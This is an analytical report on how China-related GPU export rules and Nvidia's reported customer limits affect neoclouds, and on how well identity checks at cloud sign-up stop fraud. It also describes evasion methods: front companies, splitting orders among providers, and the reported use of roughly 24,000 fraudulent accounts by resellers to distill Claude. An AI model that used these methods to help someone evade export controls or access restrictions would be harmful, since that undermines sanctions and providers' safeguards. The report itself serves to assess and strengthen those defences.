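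Nvidia began limiting its customers' business with Chinese companies before the government's new rule took effect. Udinmwen (2026) reported on 7 November, in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, that Nvidia wanted foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* describes the same reported limit as a 49% cap on Chinese customers' share of the business.

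CNBC later described the limit in terms of GPUs rather than revenue. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, relays that Nvidia would not sell to companies renting more than half their GPUs to Chinese customers. The choice of measure can affect whether a company exceeds the limit. If a neocloud rents 600 GPUs to Chinese customers at $2 an hour and 400 to others at $3.50, its Chinese customers use 60% of the GPUs but provide only 46% of the revenue.

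Either version measures something different from the government's rule, which limits the total computing power that Chinese customers can use. A neocloud with 100,000 H100s could rent 49,000 to Chinese companies under Nvidia's cap, which is more than 60 times the amount allowed without a licence. A neocloud with 600 H100s that rents 400 to Chinese companies would break Nvidia's cap but stay well below the legal limit.

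According to Stan, CNBC reported on 26 November that some sellers had gone further after the rule took effect and were refusing to supply neoclouds that would rent any of the resulting capacity to Chinese companies. The report relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Nvidia did not immediately respond to it.

Nvidia now also wants to know who the end users are, and reportedly requires neoclouds to submit lists of their customers, with each customer's capacity needs, before it allocates any GPUs. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, cites The Information for this and adds that Nvidia has not published the requirement. A neocloud that doesn't know who uses its GPUs would have trouble producing the list, so the requirement gives it a strong commercial reason to question its resellers.

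The lists may be of limited use for enforcing export controls. A customer list submitted before the chips arrive can't include customers who sign up later. Some of the neocloud's customers may also be resellers, and the list won't identify their end users unless Nvidia asks for them.

### Objections from cloud operators and Chinese companies

Cloud operators' first objection is that they lose business. Udinmwen quotes the complaint that Nvidia's threshold "will definitely hurt business", and AIAIAI.FYI cites SemiAnalysis's count of $12.58 billion in AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the November rule. Thousands of Nvidia's B300 GPUs, many meant for data centres serving Chinese customers, have been put up for resale. Asian data centres are looking for American customers instead, and Stan reports that B300 rental prices fell about 7% in a month.

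Nvidia learns from the customer lists who a neocloud's customers are and how fast the neocloud expects to grow, and it also decides which neoclouds get scarce chips. A neocloud might therefore reasonably prefer to give the names to an auditor or a regulator. There is also no public procedure for challenging a seller's refusal, although there is one for appealing a government licensing decision.

A Chinese company can object that the sellers' reported ban covers far more than the law does. The government's rule exempts commercial recommender systems and allows a data centre to rent several hundred H100s to Chinese customers without a licence. Under the sellers' ban, a neocloud could lose its supply for renting eight GPUs to a Shanghai biotech company or an online shop, even if the customer had done nothing wrong and the government had not asked anyone to refuse them.

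The sellers' best defence is that a complete ban is easy to apply. A server maker can't monitor how many GPUs a neocloud in Thailand rents to Chinese customers each week, and it could lose access to American chips if it makes a mistake. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, has defended the government's rule by saying that companies were getting around the controls through smuggling and remote access. The Chinese government has threatened countermeasures.

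### The new incentive to hide

A ban on open renting gives customers a new reason to lie. In 2025, INF Tech could deal with Indosat under its own name. Today, Indosat would need a licence to serve a company in INF Tech's position, and it might refuse to apply for one if its chip supplier objected to Chinese customers.

An intermediary can earn a lot by helping such a company hide. Renting 1,000 H100s for a year at $3 an hour each costs about $26 million. If the hidden user pays a 20% premium to whoever signs the contract, the intermediary earns more than $5 million a year, while a shell company costs at most a few thousand dollars.

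The sellers' ban may lead even a Chinese company that can legally rent GPUs to hide its identity. A neocloud may turn the company away under its real name to protect its own chip supply, but the company may get its eight GPUs by signing up through a friend's company in Singapore. The neocloud's records then don't show the real customer, and it may undercount the computing power it supplies to Chinese companies. Nvidia's percentage cap creates less of this pressure because a neocloud can acknowledge some Chinese customers without losing its supply.

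Neoclouds have a similar incentive not to look too closely, because one that discovers a Chinese user behind a reseller may lose both the revenue and its next shipment of GPUs. Regulators and suppliers could reduce this incentive by being more lenient with neoclouds that promptly report such users than with those that wait for someone else to find out.

Instead of hiding its identity, a Chinese company can ask a provider to apply for a licence, rent in the United States where the law still allows it, or use chips in China. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis expects Chinese AI companies may train their models at home and run the finished models abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security has also warned that it may impose import restrictions or new licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion, and may put foreigners involved in evasion on the Entity List. These threats make the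 intermediary's $5 million less attractive.

Providers should be most alert in the weeks before 17 February 2027, when the grace period for existing Chinese customers ends. A Chinese customer may close its account in January, and a new Singapore company may then ask for the same number of GPUs in the same data centre. If the new company also wants to keep the old customer's stored files, the provider should find out who will use them before turning the machines back on.

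## Estimating how much checks at sign-up can stop

The November rule gives more people a reason to lie about who they are, so providers and regulators need a rough estimate of how many false identities sign-up checks would catch. The table lists the check most likely to have stopped each documented case.

| Case | Check most likely to have stopped it | How sure |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, 2017–18 | Asking Riot, through contact details already on file, whether Merrill had opened the account | Fairly sure |
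| Parks, 2021 | Linking his new accounts to the ones just suspended | Fairly sure for the later accounts, but it couldn't have stopped the first |
| PURPLEURCHIN, 2019–22 | Linking accounts with similar names and workloads | Fairly sure at first, less so once the group randomised its names |
| Microsoft's Russian subsidiary, settled in 2023 | Contacting the end customer independently | Unsure, because employees helped hide the customer |
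| Miners on Coursera's free access, 2023 | None at sign-up, but Google could have blocked work outside the course | Fairly sure |
| iFlytek, 2023 | None, because the rental was probably lawful | Fairly sure, though the provider is unknown |
| Shenzhen University, 2024 | Asking Yunda for the end user, though AWS could still have accepted the order | Fairly sure |
| INF Tech, 2025 | None, because Indosat knew its customer | Very sure |
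| Megaspeed's rentals | None, because Megaspeed presumably knew its customers | Fairly sure |
| Chip purchases by SenseTime and Chinese universities | None, because the buyers opened no cloud account | Very sure |

Checking passports more closely isn't the best remedy in any of these cases. A live face check might have stopped Ho, but only until he forged a licence with his own photograph.

The table leaves out undetected fraud. Evaders who pay on time are the hardest to detect, so the missing cases are probably more like the ones that worry export-control officials than the ones in the table.

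A list of frauds that got through is also biased in the other direction. It leaves out people whom an ordinary card or phone check turned away, so it makes those checks look less useful than they are.

### What a 90% catch rate means

Suppose 100,000 people apply for accounts and 1% of them, or 1,000, use a false identity. A check that catches 90% of the fraudulent applicants and rejects 3% of the honest ones will stop 900 frauds and let 100 in. It will also reject 2,970 honest people, about three for every fraud it stops.

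The result depends heavily on how common fraud is. If only 0.1% of applicants were fraudulent, the same check would refuse about 33 honest people for every fraudulent one. An error rate of 3% is also optimistic. The best product that Fatima and colleagues tested on people's own phones refused 10.5% of genuine users, which would be more than 10,000 people in this example.

Whether the check is worth running depends on what each fraud would have cost. A thief who uses eight H100s for 48 hours at $3 per GPU-hour takes $1,152 of computing. Stopping 900 such thieves saves about $1.04 million, or $349 for each honest applicant refused. If the average honest customer would have brought in more than $349 in profit, the provider loses money on the check, even if the check is free to run.

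With a starting quota of one GPU, the saving falls to $44 for each honest applicant refused. This supports reserving the expensive checks for customers who ask for a larger quota.

Human review can admit some of the honest applicants whom the checks refused. If everyone refused requests a review and the reviewer admits 80% of the honest people, only 594 of them remain refused. But if the reviewer also admits 10% of the 900 false applicants, the number of false accounts rises from 100 to 190.

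### What happens when fraudsters try again

The 90% in that example is a share of applications, which isn't the same as a share of people. A fraudster with a 10% chance of passing on each attempt has a much better chance overall. Over 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

**1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%**

Suppose the 1,000 false applications came from 50 people who each tried 20 times. The provider would still stop about 900 applications, a 90% catch rate, but about 44 of the 50 people would get at least one account.

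Repeated attempts can offset the gain from a more accurate check. If the chance of passing on each attempt falls from 10% to 5%, the fraudster's chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts falls from 88% to 64%. At 1% per attempt it falls to 18%, but about 210 attempts would bring it back to 88%. PURPLEURCHIN opened free accounts fast enough to make 210 attempts in about an hour, although it didn't have to produce a passport for each one.

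The chance of fraud succeeding falls a lot when the provider can link attempts. If it recognises and refuses a returning fraudster four times out of five, each attempt after the first has a 2% chance of passing, and the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts falls to 39%. With perfect linking, the chance would stay at 10%, because every attempt after the first would be refused. In this example, linking most returning fraudsters therefore reduces the chance of success more than halving the error rate of the document check would.

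Low quotas also work better alongside checks. A thief who wants 256 GPUs and can get eight per account needs 32 accounts. If one attempt in ten succeeds, that would take about 320 attempts on average. Each attempt adds to the risk that the thief will reuse a card or laptop the provider already knows.

Real attempts aren't independent. The same bad forgery will probably fail every time, while a fraudster who finds a method that works can repeat it. In the extreme case, a 10% pass rate could mean that one fraudster in ten always passes and the other nine never do. Then only about five of the 50 people would have accounts, but each would have 20. The provider can't distinguish these situations by counting refusals. It has to work out which applications came from the same person.

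Neither example is good evidence about evaders. A front company with a genuine registration and a willing director, which needs to pass only once, may pass nearly every time, so the 90% catch rate doesn't apply to it.

### The price of a false account

A check that fraudsters can pass may still be useful if passing it costs them enough. On average, the cost of a working account is:

**cost of one attempt ÷ chance of passing**

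If each attempt to open an account costs a fraudster $5 and has a 10% chance of success, a working account costs $50 on average. A provider can raise that cost by catching more fraudsters or by making each attempt more expensive, for example by recognising devices that fraudsters reuse.

#### What sellers charge

There is good evidence on the price of getting past one common check, the code sent by text message. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a study in Science, records each day what sellers charge to receive such a code for a buyer, in 197 countries and for more than 500 platforms. Over the year to July 2025, the average price was $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but only $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in the United Kingdom. The University of Cambridge, whose researchers built the price index, attributes the high prices to the cost of SIM cards and to rules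 requiring photo ID.

Identity rules for SIM cards therefore seem to make false accounts more expensive. Japan's price is 19 times America's. But even $5 is trivial to someone who hopes to steal $1,000 of computing. The Star's *How much does an army of bots cost?* (2025) gives an average price of $0.12 for a code from Amazon, presumably for its shop rather than AWS.

Whole accounts can be even cheaper when they give little access. Microsoft's *Disrupting the gateway services to cybercrime* (2023) describes the company's legal action against Storm-1152, a group based in Vietnam that had created about 750 million false Microsoft accounts for sale. Microsoft puts the group's income at "millions of dollars". Even at $10 million, the group would have earned only a little over a cent per account, and some of that money came from selling tools to get past CAPTCHAs.

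Microsoft got a court order to seize the group's American infrastructure and take down its websites. It said it aimed to slow criminals down and raise their costs, and it expected other sellers to adapt. It also observed that criminals need more accounts when companies shut the false ones down quickly. Likewise, if a GPU provider halves the life of a false account, a thief has to buy twice as many.

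Accounts with more privileges appear to cost more. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* found shops openly advertising AWS accounts and TikTok accounts that had supposedly passed China's identity checks. One shop offered Google advertising accounts, including some it described as especially trusted, for between £5 and €300. These advertisements don't prove that the accounts worked or that anybody paid the asking price.

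A provider could learn more by having investigators buy false accounts on its own service, as Microsoft did in the Storm-1152 case. It could see which checks the sellers had passed, close the accounts and follow the price over time. A rising price might mean the checks had improved, but it could also reflect higher demand. The Star reports that prices for false social media accounts rise before national elections, and the price of a false cloud account might rise during a GPU shortage.

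#### What a GPU account is worth to a thief

The next table compares the value of a stolen account under two sets of limits, assuming H100s rent for $3 an hour. It uses two mining returns, the 28 cents per dollar that Parks earned and the more pessimistic two cents used earlier for mining today.

| Use of the GPUs | Eight GPUs for 48 hours | One GPU for six hours |
|---|---|---|
| Mining at 28 cents per dollar | $323 | $5 |
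| Mining at two cents per dollar | $23 | $0.36 |
| AI work the thief would otherwise have paid for | $1,152 | $18 |

If a working account costs $50, a miner earning two cents per dollar loses money even with eight GPUs, while someone using the account for AI work still makes a large profit. With one GPU and a six-hour limit, none of the three uses is worth $50. As long as quotas and monitoring keep an account worth less than it costs to get, the provider doesn't need a sign-up check that stops everyone.

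#### False accounts used to copy AI models

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes the closest recent comparison to a large evasion campaign. Anthropic doesn't sell access to its AI model, Claude, in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. It says three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, got access anyway through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. They allegedly collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models, a technique called distillation. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.

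Much of this probably applies to GPU accounts too. The companies allegedly couldn't buy the service under their own names, so they used resellers that ran the false accounts. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. Anthropic connected accounts through shared payment methods, network addresses and the timing of requests, as a GPU provider might.

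Anthropic has since tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it calls the most commonly exploited routes for opening false accounts. A GPU provider that gives students or start-ups easier terms should expect fraudsters to pose as them.

The number of accounts in these campaigns is a less useful guide to fraud involving cloud GPU accounts. The campaigns averaged under 700 exchanges per account, and a company can collect that kind of data in thousands of separate pieces. But training a large model requires many GPUs with fast connections between them, so 24,000 accounts with one GPU each would be a very poor substitute for one large cluster.

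An evader who wants a cluster therefore needs a few convincing accounts, and can spend much more on each. The intermediary in the earlier example could earn more than $5 million by fronting for a hidden user of 1,000 H100s. A provider can't make a phone code or a forged licence cost anywhere near that much. Asking for evidence of a real business, such as customers who will confirm their purchases, is more likely to work because such evidence is slow and difficult to fake.

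### Strict checks only for the largest customers

If thorough checks cost too much for ordinary customers, a provider could limit them to the few who rent the most computing. Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 that full identity checks apply to customers using about as much computing as it took to train GPT-4, a threshold that only a handful of models would have met at the time. Heim and colleagues also focus on the few customers building the most advanced AI systems, partly to reduce the burden on everyone else.

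The cost of scrutiny is easy to justify at that size. Training GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which would take about 13.6 million GPU-hours on H100s running at 40% of their peak speed. At $3 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $41 million, and a $50,000 investigation of the customer would add about 0.1%.

These customers are also easy to notice, because they usually negotiate their contracts. Egan and Heim propose that providers track each customer's use and issue warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access.

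Banking shows what the alternative can cost. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions worldwide spent $274.1 billion in 2022 complying with financial-crime rules.

#### Splitting the work

Egan and Heim expected most customers to fall far below or far above the threshold, because the largest AI developers use so much more computing than anyone else. That expectation is reasonable for customers who don't care where the threshold is, but an evader who knows it can stay just below it.

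An evader could divide a $41 million training run among five front companies, each with a different provider. Each company would spend about $8 million, well under the threshold. Training would be slower, because GPUs in five distant data centres exchange data much more slowly than GPUs in one building. But the slowdown is small for work that divides easily, such as serving a finished model to users or running many small experiments.

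Egan and Heim suggest that providers share information to find customers who split their orders among them. One method, private set intersection, lets two companies find which customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. American competition law may limit what rivals can share, so Egan and Heim recommend official guidance or new legislation. But comparing customer names wouldn't link front companies with different names. Providers would have to compare owners or sources of payment, which are more sensitive and harder to match.

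The November rule deals with some of this by counting linked data centres together. Three unrelated data centres could probably each rent 700 H100s to the same Chinese company without a licence. If the company combined the chips to train one model, the data centres might count as linked, but their operators might not know the company had done this.

#### Small jobs that matter

Egan and Heim accept that their threshold would miss some dangerous work. They mention existing models that don't need massive amounts of computing but raise concerns about biological and chemical weapons or help with targeted cyberattacks. They would leave those risks to other safeguards, because monitoring every AI model would burden the industry and produce too much information to be useful.

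The threshold would also have exempted the thieves, Ho and Parks, who together used about $9 million of computing, less than a quarter of $41 million. INF Tech's 2,300 GPUs could have passed the threshold in under four months of heavy use, but the company gave its real name. Sanctions have no minimum size, so every customer needs at least a basic check against the lists.

No single threshold suits all these purposes. For AI training, the total amount of computing is a sensible measure. Under the November rule, providers must count the computing power available to Chinese customers at any one time. For theft, the best measure is how much a customer owes. A thorough check before any account could owe more than $50,000 would have caught Ho and Parks long before their debts reached millions of dollars.

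Egan and Heim suggested combining their proposal with lighter checks for all cloud customers under President Trump's 2021 order. This combination seems better than strict checks for everybody or no checks below $41 million. The lighter checks would collect enough information to connect accounts to each other, and the provider could save its investigators for the largest accounts.

Any threshold set as a fixed amount of computing will also go out of date. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, note that better training methods steadily reduce the computing needed for a given capability. If the requirement halved every year, a $41 million training run would cost about $5 million after three years, at the same GPU prices. They recommend that an expert panel regularly revise the threshold, using tests of what models can do. But lowering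 it would subject more customers to the checks, which would be affordable for a smaller share of them.

### Where refused applicants go

An applicant refused by one provider may try another. Suppose a provider introduces a check that stops 900 of the 1,000 fraudsters who would otherwise have opened accounts there. If 540 of those 900 succeed at another provider, fraud falls by 90% at the first provider but by only 36% overall. These figures are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones for cloud GPUs. The difference matters more to a regulator than to the first provider, which benefits even when fraudsters move to a competitor.

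The documented cases show that fraudsters can spread their accounts across providers, but not how many try another provider after being refused. Parks used two large providers. PURPLEURCHIN targeted several platforms at once, and Morin reports that companies responded to this kind of abuse with CAPTCHAs or by requiring a valid card. The group got past some of these defences, and Unit 42 found that simple image analysis was sometimes enough to beat the CAPTCHAs. The resellers that Anthropic describes used both Anthropic's service and other companies' clouds, so losing an account on one did them little damage.

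Refusing someone who applied honestly can also push them to reapply under a false identity. AWS barred Ho under his own name, and he returned the next year using the name Merrill.

Egan and Heim warn that American rules could send customers who value privacy to providers in countries with looser rules, and Heim and colleagues consider adoption by many countries essential for the same reason. Customers who need a very large cluster have fewer options. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide have enough power for a large training run, most of them owned by leading American technology companies. Only a minority of these data centres have the right chips.

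A Chinese company that switches from an American provider to a Japanese one would avoid an American customer identification rule, but the November export rule still applies to the chips in Japan.

Evaders could also plausibly move to GPU marketplaces, which let many separate owners rent out spare machines, though none of the documented cases involved one. A marketplace that takes payment in advance loses little to thieves, so it may not spend much on identity checks. The machines are often scattered, which makes them more useful for small jobs than for training a large model.

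Fraudsters can also break into an honest customer's account, which may already have a high quota and a good payment history. This becomes more attractive as false accounts become more expensive. Google has reported that intruders install cryptocurrency miners on cloud customers' machines, but that doesn't show that stricter sign-up checks caused them to switch methods. Even so, a provider that tightens its sign-up checks should also protect existing accounts, for example by requiring multi-factor authentication before a customer can start a GPU.

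A check that moves most fraudsters elsewhere is less useful than its catch rate suggests, but it still hinders them. They lose time, may have to accept worse hardware, and risk using a card or address that another provider recognises.

### What checks provide after they fail

Investigators can use a provider's records even when the name on the account is false. Heim and colleagues argue that such records can connect computing use to real people and, after an incident, help establish who was responsible. Egan and Heim also propose keeping records of refused requests, which could show that a person tried several names before one was accepted.

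Anthropic reports tracing some of the accounts in its case to particular researchers at DeepSeek by examining data about the accounts' requests. In the Parks case, some of the account email addresses belonged to companies he ran. Neither example depended on the provider having collected a passport.

Account records can also mislead when the customer used a stolen identity. Anyone who relied on AWS's customer details in January 2018 would have looked for Marc Merrill, whose identity had been stolen. Before a provider reports the person named on an account, it should consider whether that person is the victim.

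Finding the culprit may not lead to a conviction either. Microsoft named three people in Vietnam as the leaders of Storm-1152 and referred them to American law enforcement, which can't simply arrest people there. The threat of prosecution probably deters people in the United States more than people in Vietnam.

Asking questions also helps prosecutors. When Parks told a provider about his invented training company, he gave them another lie to put before the court. Wire fraud, the crime Parks admitted, carries up to 20 years in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (2024).

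A provider's records can also help it defend itself under the export and sanctions rules, but they can count against it if an employee noticed a warning sign and did nothing.

Liability changes providers' behaviour only if they expect enforcement. Egan and Heim describe how American regulators failed to enforce banks' reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, but customers also became more evasive. A regulator that begins enforcing identity rules for cloud providers should expect some customers to start splitting their orders.
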